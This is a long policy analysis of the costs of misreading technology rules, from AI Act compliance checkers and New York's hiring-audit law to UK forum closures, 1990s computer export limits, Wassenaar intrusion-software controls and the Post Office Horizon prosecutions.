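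The scores are encouraging but don't show that the requirements were legally right. The experts weren't lawyers, and they judged each requirement against the passages it cited, so a missing requirement couldn't lower the score. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also chose systems whose documentation contained the deciding facts, and didn't compare TERE4AI with any other tool. A second AI model agreed with the experts' majority on the correctness of all 37 requirements, but a program that approved everything would have done the same, because the majority had judged them all correct.

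The number and length of the requirements are another problem. The job-applicant tool received 126 requirements and the medical tool 124, and the sample for each system included a requirement with a description of about 300 words or more. One expert also objected that the word "must" turned two optional steps into duties. A small firm that took every line literally could do a lot of unnecessary work.

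Practitioners seem willing to use AI for this kind of work if a person checks the results. For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 people who work on AI projects and interviewed ten experts. Eight of the 15 preferred an assistant whose output a person must approve, and most would tolerate an error rate of no more than 10 per cent. The sample was small and self-selected, and two-thirds of the respondents worked at organisations with at least 250 employees.

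At an error rate of 10 per cent, about 13 of the 126 requirements would be faulty. A compliance department might find them, but in a firm without a lawyer, the person who approves the output is usually the one who needed the tool's help. Links to the source help only partly, because an owner can confirm that a quoted passage exists without knowing whether another article overrides it.

### Is a rough answer better than none?

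Tao and colleagues worry that compliance checkers give firms a false sense of compliance. A firm that files a professional-looking report may stop asking questions, much like the Hugging Face user who mistook the Commission's rough test for a legal threshold. A firm can also change its answers until it gets the result it wants. Tao and colleagues conclude that today's checkers are useful only for early orientation.

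One defence of these checkers is that many small firms would otherwise do nothing. Its strength depends on what the firms would have found out without a checker. Suppose 100 small firms sell high-risk products, and 30 of them would discover this on their own, perhaps by paying an adviser. If all 100 instead rely on a checker that correctly identifies 80 of the products, 50 more firms find out. If it identifies only 20, 10 fewer do, and the checker does more harm than good. Nobody has measured how many firms would find out on their own or how many products a checker would correctly identify.

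The two kinds of error also harm different people. A firm that wrongly believes its product is high-risk pays for unnecessary work or drops the product. If a firm wrongly believes its CV filter is minimal risk, much of the harm falls on job applicants, who never chose to trust the checker.

A rough answer is probably useful for familiar products. A CV-ranking tool and a spam filter are close to the Act's standard examples, so even a simple questionnaire should classify them correctly. The case for a rough answer is much weaker for AI inside a physical product, where employees of a very large company struggled with the questions. For these products, it would be better for a checker to refer the user to an expert.

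Checkers could also hedge more helpfully. Tao and colleagues suggest that a report should state its current conclusion, the missing fact, and how that fact would change the answer. For the ten-person firm, this might read: "Your tool is high-risk because it ranks applicants. If it only reformats their CVs, it probably isn't." An owner can act on that without knowing what profiling means.

Official examples would help the owners and the people who build the tools. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend a public catalogue of AI systems that shows how each was classified, with the reasoning for each step. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with a comprehensive list of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not. Tao and colleagues, who consulted the guidelines in June 2026, cite only a draft.

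## What it has cost when people misread technology rules

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so the best evidence of what goes wrong when people misread a rule comes from other laws on technology and personal data.

### Separating misreading from burden

A firm that understands a rule perfectly still has to spend money to obey it. The cost of misreading is the extra loss that arises because someone got the rule wrong or couldn't tell what it meant:

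*cost of misreading = loss under the mistaken reading − loss under the correct one*

Suppose the ten-person firm spends €20,000 documenting its tenants' assistant as a high-risk system, when it needed only a €1,000 notice telling people they are talking to a machine. The misreading cost €19,000. Spending the same €20,000 to document its CV filter would not be a loss, because the filter really is high-risk. The losses also have to include harm to other people, because a firm that overlooks a duty usually saves money itself.

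Misreading can cause losses through four channels.

| Channel | What happens | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Needless compliance | A firm does something the rule doesn't require of it | Facts showing the duty didn't apply, and signs that the firm thought it did |
| Unintended breach | A firm breaks a rule that it thinks doesn't apply, or that it thinks it has obeyed | A proven breach, and a record of the firm's reasoning from before anyone complained |
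| Withdrawal | Someone gives up a lawful activity | Reasons given at the time, and similar people who lawfully carried on |
| Fees for advice | Someone pays to find out what the rule means | Invoices that separate advice on coverage from work on compliance |

Behavior that looks like the result of misreading a law can have other causes. Firms sometimes do more than the law requires even when they understand it. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of a New York hiring law, mentions firms that want a better reputation than their competitors and auditors who sell their services to clients with no duty to buy them. A breach can be deliberate, and a website's owner may close it after correctly understanding the new duties. People also have reasons to exaggerate their confusion. A firm in trouble with a regulator would rather admit to a misunderstanding than to ignoring the law, and a lobbyist may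 find it easier to call a law baffling than expensive.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in New York City. They must commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

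For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits and notices in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the results and contacting employers, the researchers counted 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

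The missing audits don't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or be keeping a bad result private. It might have posted an audit that the students couldn't find, or sent its notices by email, which the students wouldn't have received because they didn't apply for jobs. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer broke the law or lawfully posted nothing. Only some of these explanations involve misreading, and an employer that decided the law didn't cover its tool may have been right.

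The city's definition makes that decision hard to check. Suppose two employers buy the same program for ranking CVs. The first gives the ranking 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions, and gives experience and an interview 30 per cent each. The second gives the ranking 30 per cent and the other two 35 per cent each. The law covers only the first employer's use of the program, and a candidate rejected by either can't see the weights.

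Even the employer may not know whether the law applies. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, a trade report from September 2023, Fleischer-Black describes a problem that the lawyer K.C. Halm raised. If a tool discards hundreds of applications and leaves 30 for a recruiter to read, the employer may feel that a human made the decision. But the tool's output was arguably the only factor in rejecting the other applicants, in which case the law would apply.

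Many employers seem to have used the definition to conclude that they were exempt. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An auditor told Fleischer-Black that several of his clients had put their audits aside after the city changed the definition in April 2023, reasoning that people were involved enough in their decisions. These employers had read the rule closely, with professional help, so at least some of them probably avoided the duty lawfully.

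A few others do seem to have misread the rule. In some of the statements the students found, employers told candidates that they didn't rely solely on automated tools. That doesn't exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that outweighs every other factor. Fleischer-Black also reports that a lawyer suggested some companies may have taken "publish" to mean showing the results only to candidates, which could be an honest mistake or a self-serving one.

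Some employers also appear to have broken the law deliberately. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a system the law covered and then declined to publish it. These clients understood their duty. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. The published audits are consistent with employers keeping bad results private. An impact ratio compares a group's success rate with that of the most successful group, and US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market would fail that test.

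We cannot say how much each explanation contributed. Fleischer-Black cites studies in which about 75 per cent of large companies used such tools. If that were true of the 267 employers with New York jobs, about 200 would have used one, and the researchers would have found no public audit for some 186 of those. All 186 could have been lawfully outside the definition, or nearly all could have been breaking the law.

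The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the potential problems involved matters such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and how companies posted the results. They write for a consultancy that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

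The 17 problems are better evidence of unintended breach than the missing audits, because a company that publishes an audit has accepted that the law applies and is at least trying to obey it. But the Comptroller called these problems only potential violations. The sample of 32 companies also can't show how many employers that published no audit were in breach, since the department picked the sample from lists of companies that had already published one.

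The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its methods were unlikely to find any. It relied mainly on complaints, and 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but declined to investigate why so few people complain. Even specialists disagree about the department's powers. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that it had this power and rarely used it.

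Some employers also pay for advice on whether the law covers them. DLA Piper, a law firm that profits from such advice, calls the question "highly fact-specific" and suggests working with lawyers to answer it. It doesn't say how much employers spend.

The definition probably kept the number of audits low more than ignorance did, because it let informed employers argue that they were exempt and left outsiders unable to challenge them. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that produces a score or ranking of candidates, however the employer says it uses the result. That test would be easier to apply because an employer could look at what the software produces. But it might be too broad, since it would also cover employers that barely glance at the ranking.

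### The small-firm exemption in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained an exemption that small firms could easily misread. In the version that took effect in 2018, organisations with fewer than 250 employees didn't have to keep records of how they used personal data. But the exemption didn't apply if the use was likely to put people's rights at risk, was more than occasional, or involved sensitive information such as health data. A ten-person firm that paid its staff every month used their data regularly, so it had to keep records. An owner who remembered only the number 250 and kept no records would have broken the law without meaning to.

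The text shows how this mistake could happen but not how many firms made it. Surveys of what firms spent on the GDPR can't show this either. If a firm reports spending €10,000, the total may include records it had to keep, consent forms it didn't need and a lawyer's fee for advice on which were required. Asking owners whether they found the law difficult doesn't help, because they may mean it was hard to understand or expensive to carry out. To isolate misreading, researchers would have to run something like Diver's experiment on small-firm owners.

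### Privacy law before the Virginia Tech shooting

On 16 April 2007, a student at Virginia Tech in the United States killed 32 students and staff. People at the university had known of worrying incidents involving him, but no one had all the information. Police Magazine reports that the campus police, the counselling centre, the dean of students and the office responsible for student discipline did not tell one another about their concerns because they believed the law forbade it.

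They were largely wrong. The state governor's review panel concluded that federal and state privacy laws "afford ample leeway to share information in potentially dangerous situations". *Failure to Communicate Played Role in Va. Tech Tragedy*, a news report for psychiatrists, quotes the panel's finding that all the parties thought federal laws on health and education records prohibited sharing such information. The research organisation CNA (2025) notes that the panel also blamed inconsistent readings of the university's policies.

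A second review suggests that the same confusion existed elsewhere. After the shooting, President George W. Bush sent three cabinet members to meet officials, educators, police and mental health specialists in a dozen states, in sessions of 20 to 90 people. Their *Report to the President on Issues Raised by the Virginia Tech Tragedy* (Leavitt and Gonzales, 2007) describes confusion and differing interpretations in every breakout session. Participants had heard of the two main federal laws, HIPAA for health records and FERPA for education records, but many misunderstood their scope. Some described cases in which they had wrongly believed that federal law barred them from sharing information or made them liable if they did, and others didn't know about the exceptions. Almost everyone thought that these fears and misunderstandings restricted sharing more than the law did.

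This is a case of withdrawal, because staff at Virginia Tech remembered the ban, missed the exceptions, and gave up something the law allowed. Fear of liability may have made that mistake more likely, since a counsellor could easily imagine a complaint about a broken confidence but not the consequences of keeping one. With the GDPR's exemption, readers can easily make the opposite mistake of remembering the exemption and forgetting its limits.

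The evidence that people misread the law is fairly strong. The governor's panel interviewed more than 200 people, and the federal review heard similar accounts in other states. The panel had only four months and couldn't compel witnesses. But TriData's *Mass Shootings at Virginia Tech* (2009) reconsidered the findings and found that new information, including the student's missing file from the counselling centre, tended to reinforce them. Some doubt remains because, after a disaster, staff might prefer to blame a confusing law for their silence. The confusion wasn't entirely their fault. According to Police Magazine, the panel also found flaws in Virginia's mental health laws and thought HIPAA was hard to apply in schools and universities.

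It is much harder to say what harm the misreading caused. Even if staff had shared what they knew, someone would still have had to recognise the danger and act in time, a point Leavitt and Gonzales make in more general terms. Their review didn't investigate the shooting itself. The 32 deaths therefore can't be attributed to the misreading of privacy law, although better information might have given the university a chance to prevent them.

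### Small forums and the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires many websites that host user posts to assess the risk of illegal content and deal with it. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, estimates on its page *Helping small services navigate the Online Safety Act* that the Act covers more than 100,000 services, from the largest social networks to the smallest community forums.

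LFGSS, a London cycling forum, was one of the best-known small casualties. In *Lfgss shutting down 16th March 2025*, its owner announced that it would close the day before enforcement began, along with their other forums. They ran just over 300 in all, with 275,000 active users a month, or about 900 per forum.

The owner had little doubt that the Act applied. Techdirt's *Death Of A Forum* quotes the announcement on LFGSS as saying "we fall firmly into scope". But the owner couldn't determine how much danger the Act would put them in. They conceded that the risk looked low at first glance, though in 28 years of running forums they had seen angry users retaliate against moderation with fake copyright notices and attempts to take away the site's domain name. They feared that the Act would create "a massive liability".

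Ofcom's answer was that small services are unlikely to need to close. If a service has properly assessed its risks and found them low, Ofcom expects only basic measures:

- clear terms and conditions
- a way for users to complain
- the ability to take illegal content down quickly
- a named person who is responsible for compliance.

Ofcom says that it is not trying to penalise small, low-risk services that act in good faith, and that it will usually give a service the chance to fix a problem before taking formal action. It also offers a step-by-step toolkit and an online tool for checking whether the rules apply to a service.

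Techdirt described heavier duties, including fully staffed moderation teams and proactive measures to protect children. An owner who relied on this could have overestimated what a low-risk forum had to do. At least one forum owner reached a conclusion closer to Ofcom's. In *UK Online Safety Regulations and impact on Forums*, a discussion on a forum-software website, the owner says they named themselves as the responsible person, completed a risk assessment that found negligible risk, and concluded that they didn't need to do anything more for the moment, and they wonder why other forums are closing.

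That owner may have been overconfident, since nobody seems to have checked the assessment. The LFGSS owner, meanwhile, may have read the Act correctly. If each of the 300 forums needed its own risk assessment, and each assessment took half a day, the owner would have faced 150 working days of unpaid work, even with a perfect understanding of the law. Bolton made a similar objection when replying to Ofcom's consultation as an individual. Bolton accepted that small, low-risk services would have lighter duties, but still called the proposals disproportionate for volunteer-run hobby forums that never host illegal content.

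Ofcom's enforcement record offers some support for its reassurance. According to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom opened an enforcement programme in September 2026 that focuses on adult sites and messaging services, and had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk. It plans to extend the work to smaller high-risk services. The owner of LFGSS couldn't have known this in March 2025. The current version of Ofcom's page for small services also came too late to help, because it refers to an event held that June.

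LFGSS therefore clearly shows an owner deciding to withdraw, but it is weak evidence that the owner misread the Act. A more legible law might have reassured the owner about the likely consequences, but it wouldn't have removed the work of complying or guaranteed how Ofcom would act. A better test would compare forums of similar size and risk, some that closed and some that stayed open, by asking their owners what they thought the Act required.

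### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, such as software that unfairly rejects job or loan applicants from a particular group. The law's duties for developers and the businesses that used their systems were due to start on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed them to 30 June 2026. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado repealed the law on 14 May 2026, before they took effect, and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

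The new law also faces obstacles. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law. The state's attorney general published draft rules for the new law on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, about two months before businesses would have to comply.

One explanation for this history is that small firms couldn't understand the 2024 law. Another is that businesses understood it well enough and objected to the burden. If the first is right, firms should mainly want definitions and examples, and a clearer text with the same duties should satisfy them. If the second is right, they should want fewer duties, narrower coverage or more time, however clear the text is.

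The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked for both kinds of change in its comments on the October draft. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) says the attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them or giving examples. This complaint about clarity is fair, because a firm can't plan around an undefined promise. But Crenshaw also calls some provisions operationally infeasible and says others go further than the statute. He asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, or for a grace period or staged deadlines. A business that understood every word might want extra time as much as a confused one, so that request alone doesn't show whether the rules were misunderstood.

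The letter is poor evidence about small firms in particular, because the Chamber represents businesses of every size. xAI's lawsuit does not show that a ten-person firm was confused either. The federal government had its own reasons for opposing the 2024 law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, July 2026) reported that the law was still at the centre of federal objections although Colorado had already repealed it.

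Businesses may have opposed Colorado's original AI law because they misunderstood it or because they found its duties burdensome. The record fits the second explanation at least as well as the first, and it contains no test of what small firms understood. Rewriting the law more clearly without changing its duties would have separated the two explanations, but Colorado never tried that. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the replacement as moving the focus from the technology itself to the outcomes it produces. If businesses like the new law better, that could be because they understand it or because its requirements are different.

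The size of any cost is equally uncertain. Crenshaw says the state published no quantitative analysis of what compliance with the new rules would cost, and asks it to produce one. Any estimate from the Chamber would come from an interested party, and an estimate of total compliance costs wouldn't isolate the cost of misreading. Firms that began preparing early for the 2024 law probably wasted some money on lawyers and paperwork. They had read the law correctly at the time, and the loss came from the legislature changing it, although a firm might record that loss in the same way as needless compliance.

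| Case | Channel | Size of cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144: missing audits | Unintended breach, mixed with deliberate breach and lawful avoidance | Unknown. Researchers found public audits for 18 of 391 employers | Strong that few audits were public, weak on why |
| Local Law 144: faulty audits | Unintended breach | No money figure. At least 17 potential problems in 32 companies' audits | Moderate, since the companies were trying to comply but the violations are unproven |
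| Local Law 144: deciding who is covered | Fees for advice | Unknown | Weak, and partly from firms that sell advice |
| GDPR record-keeping exemption | Unintended breach | Unknown | Weak. The wording makes the mistake easy but doesn't show how common it was |
| Virginia Tech | Withdrawal from lawful information-sharing | Impossible to say how many of the 32 deaths, if any, better sharing would have prevented | Fairly strong that staff misread the law, weak that this changed the outcome |
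| LFGSS and its sister forums | Withdrawal | Announced closure of about 300 forums with 275,000 monthly users | Strong on the owner's decision, weak that misreading caused it |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Possibly fees for advice and needless compliance | No official figure | Weak, and mostly from interested parties |

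## When lawmakers misunderstand the technology

Employers and universities can misread a sound rule, but lawmakers who misunderstand the technology can also write a rule that won't achieve its aim even when people follow it exactly. Few researchers have measured how well legislators understand AI. Older computer laws provide better evidence because their technical mistakes have had time to cause harm.

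### What legislators know about AI

Surveys of American officials mostly record how informed they feel or which policies they support. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials from counties, cities and townships, with 524 respondents in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it. Across both surveys, 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, and 30 per cent felt adequately informed. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 74 per cent in 2023.

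Many officials therefore wanted rules on a subject they felt unready to handle. Someone can see that a technology needs a rule without knowing which one. But the survey can't show whether the 30 per cent who felt confident knew more than the rest. Local officials also don't vote on laws for frontier developers, and their answers are now more than three years old.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022. About 96 per cent supported the careful management of AI, and 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating now than to wait. Only 45 per cent would support a more specific proposal, a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

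Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous March 2026 survey that only 40 members of Ohio's legislature answered. Most used AI in their legislative work, but they remained unsure how to regulate it and who should do so.

A bill that Idaho considered in 2019 illustrates legislators' difficulties with the technology. It covered software that estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. According to Jacobson and colleagues, the original text required proof that such software was "free of bias", a phrase that can refer to more than one property.

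| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Later arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged by the tool | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and arrested again | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged but not arrested again | 20 | 8 |

The tool looks unbiased by two measures and biased by a third. In both groups, 60 per cent of its warnings are right and it catches 60 per cent of future arrests. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 defendants in group A who are not later arrested, or 40 per cent, and only 8 of the 80 in group B, or 10 per cent. When the groups' arrest rates differ, an imperfect tool can't have all three figures equal across the groups. A law that requires the tool to be unbiased has to specify which figure must be equal.

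Idaho's legislators dropped the requirement and instead gave the public access to the documents behind each tool, with no exception for trade secrets. The amended bill passed unanimously. Both technical doubts and politics contributed to the change, since one opponent denied that the bias existed. Compliance with the final rule was much easier to check, but people reading the documents had to judge for themselves whether a tool was biased.

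### Attention and learning

Experts who want to inform legislators first have to get their attention. Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) describes an experiment on how to do that. The two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the United States. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Each message contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

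The researchers recorded who clicked the links and who registered for or attended a webinar in December 2021. Compared with the background message, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the background message, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story.

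*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), a later article for the London School of Economics, concludes that stories appear to help legislators learn about an issue quickly. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it measured clicks and attendance, not knowledge. A reader of the Williams story might learn that facial recognition can misidentify people, or might wrongly conclude that it usually does. Legislatures with more resources also responded more, so such outreach may miss legislators with the least access to advice.

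*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* comes closer to measuring understanding, although it is about public spending. Legislators had inaccurate and biased beliefs about what proposals would cost, but their beliefs became more accurate when they received expert research. They largely resembled the public in both respects. This suggests that legislators can learn from experts when the information concerns a specific proposal.

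Not every lawmaker has to learn about the technology directly. When legislators join a new committee, their usual allies start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects, according to research discussed in an interview by the Niskanen Center, a think tank. A few well-informed members can therefore guide many others, but their mistakes can spread the same way.

### Where legislators get technical advice

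From 1972 to 1995, the US Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment. Its roughly 750 reports each explained a technology and set out policy options without recommending one. In 1988, the office warned that the software for a proposed missile-defence system might fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it in a war. Critics thought the reports took too long and duplicated other agencies' work. A new Republican majority stopped the office's funding in 1995, saving about $20 million a year.

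No single body replaced the Office of Technology Assessment. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019. Congress also borrows specialists such as Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory from 2003 to 2022. *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) draws on her appointment. An adviser like this can answer a question the same afternoon, but Congress loses that knowledge when the adviser leaves.

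Companies also offer to explain the technology. Sludge (2026), an investigative news site, reports that a non-profit partly backed by Google and Amazon has spent a year flying congressional aides to AI companies for tours. The engineers there know the technology well, but the companies have an interest in the laws the aides help write.

State legislatures often rely on their own staff to explain AI. The North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Study* (2026), a background memo for a committee, starts with the federal definition of AI and covers subjects from economic opportunities to AI exceeding human control. Other states use task forces, but these may not include experts. According to the Kansas Health Institute's *AI Legislative Advisory Body Evidence Table* (2026), a body proposed in Alaska would consist of seven legislators. Some lawmakers now ask chatbots. *Artificial intelligence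 crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) describes a South Dakota representative who compares chatbots to the books and internet searches that legislators used before.

Technical advice has become partisan. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, support for increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. Both parties were equally willing to hear from academics on specific questions, such as the ethics of AI, so separate studies of such questions might win broader support than a permanent office.

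### Computers that were too fast to export

In the 1990s, the United States required a licence to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China, India and Russia. It wanted to keep powerful machines away from weapons designers and foreign armed forces. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a higher figure meant more raw speed in principle, but did not show how well a machine would perform a particular task.

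The rule was easy to read, but it depended on fast computers remaining rare. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, and the government had to keep raising it. In 1999, Apple advertised its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, by boasting that the US government had classified it as a weapon.

| Date | Licence needed above | Multiple of the 1996 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (civilian buyers) | 1 |
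| 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (civilian buyers) | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 4 |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 12 |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 27 |

On average, the limit doubled about every fifteen months. An exporter who had learned the number one year could easily be wrong the next.

The second mistake was to treat each computer separately. Engineers can connect many small machines into a cluster and divide a large calculation among them. If a buyer had purchased ten computers in 2000, each rated at 20,000 MTOPS, none would have needed a licence, but together they would have had a theoretical speed of 200,000 MTOPS, seven times the limit. The cluster would lose some of that speed because its machines have to exchange data, but the loss can be small for calculations that divide neatly. In December, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" because it couldn't prevent this kind of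 clustering.

After 1996, exporters could sell many computers to civilian buyers without a licence, but they also had to determine for themselves whether a buyer was really military. The technical measure did not help them, because a computer's speed does not show who will use it. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that several computers went without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user in 1997. Congress then required companies to notify the government before such exports.

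The total harm is hard to estimate. Manufacturers had to seek permission to sell machines that were becoming ordinary, while a determined buyer could get around the limit with cheaper machines. Raising the limit didn't solve the problem either. The government justified the 2002 increase mainly by arguing that faster machines would soon be widely available. *GAO*, a news report from IT World Canada, quotes the auditors' conclusion that the increases "were not adequately justified". Wide availability shows that a control will be hard to enforce, but it doesn't show what a weapons laboratory could do with the machine.

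The auditors had recommended that a panel of experts look for better controls in 2000. In 2006, the United States replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", calculated as

*sum over all processors of (weight × peak speed).*

The new measure counts only high-precision floating-point arithmetic, which scientific simulations need. It multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight and adds the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. For example, an ordinary processor with a peak speed of 8 billion operations per second scores 0.0024 "weighted teraflops". The initial limit was 0.75, so a machine needed 313 of these processors to exceed it, but only 105 vector processors of the same speed.

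The new score better reflected the work that worried officials, but it was harder for non-experts to read than the old limit. The limit also still went out of date, and governments have raised it several times since. Today's training-compute thresholds largely avoid the clustering problem because they count the arithmetic done on all the machines used, but they go out of date in a similar way.

### Controls on intrusion software

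The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on which weapons and sensitive technologies to control, then regulate exports under their own laws. In 2013 its 41 members added "intrusion software" to the list of controlled items. The aim was to protect activists and dissidents from surveillance by their governments, according to *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014).

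In outline, the definition covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, if it also extracted or changed data, or altered a program's normal path so that the program ran instructions from outside. The controls covered products for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

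But defenders use the same techniques. For example, a researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser might prove it is serious by writing a short program that gets past the browser's protections and makes the browser open the computer's calculator. The program is harmless, but it fits the definition because it defeats a protection and runs outside instructions. The browser's maker needs to know how the program works to fix the flaw. If the maker is abroad, explaining this could count as exporting knowledge for developing intrusion software.

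In October 2014, Bratus and colleagues warned of extensive harm to research and defensive software and proposed different wording. Just Security, a legal website, similarly noted that regulators would struggle to control spyware such as FinFisher without also catching automatic software updaters or information about software flaws.

The warnings became urgent in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to implement the controls. SC Media's *Unsuitable addendum* describes predictions that an American who found a flaw in a foreign company's software would need a licence before telling the company, and might need one to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity industry remains concerned over Wassenaar Arrangement* quotes the objection that researchers often report flaws to anonymous company email addresses, so they can't know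 the nationality of the person who will read the message.

Most of the evidence of harm is predictions by an industry that wanted weaker controls. The 2015 draft never took effect, and nobody can count the flaws that researchers kept to themselves. But at least one company, HP, withdrew from a lawful activity. In 2015 it stopped sponsoring a Tokyo hacking contest where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, and it cited the complexity of the rules.

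The US government announced that it would not implement the 2013 controls and would try to have them deleted, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States update*. The controls stayed, but in December 2017 the members agreed on exemptions. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, credits American negotiators with the exemptions. The controls on technical knowledge no longer apply when people share it to report a flaw or respond to a cyberattack. A participant in the talks, writing in The Hill, called the progress "substantial and important".

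The exemptions make the text longer but easier to apply, because researchers usually know whether they are reporting a flaw. They leave the original definition largely in place, and Bill Wright of the security company Symantec told CyberScoop that it was still far too broad, although the changes dealt with some of the worst effects. These changes took four years. In 2021 the United States finally published its own version, with a broad exception for cybersecurity work.

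### The presumption that computers work

The third case comes from England and Wales, where courts follow a rule that anyone could understand. They presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had previously put the burden of proof on anyone relying on a computer's output. They had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, and that it was working properly or its faults had not affected the result. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and the presumption applied from 2000.

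The Law Commission had accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from data entry mistakes. Mason (2025) argues in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a submission to the government, that the Commission wrongly based its advice on breathalysers. A breathalyser does one job, and the police can check it against a known sample. A national accounting system contains far more code and many connections between computers, and a fault may appear only under rare conditions and produce a wrong number that looks correct.

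Even a very reliable system can be unreliable evidence in a dispute. If a company has 10,000 branches and its software produces a false shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000, then 12 of its 120,000 accounts each year will show money missing that nobody took. If staff steal from another 24 branches, the company sees 36 shortfalls, and a third of them are false. The software is right 99.99 per cent of the time, but a court that relied on this figure would badly underestimate the chance that a particular defendant was innocent.

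Something like this happened at the Post Office. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu that sometimes showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, though its real error rate is unknown. Many of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches were accused of theft or false accounting, and many went to prison. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. The government has since paid more than £1 billion in compensation.

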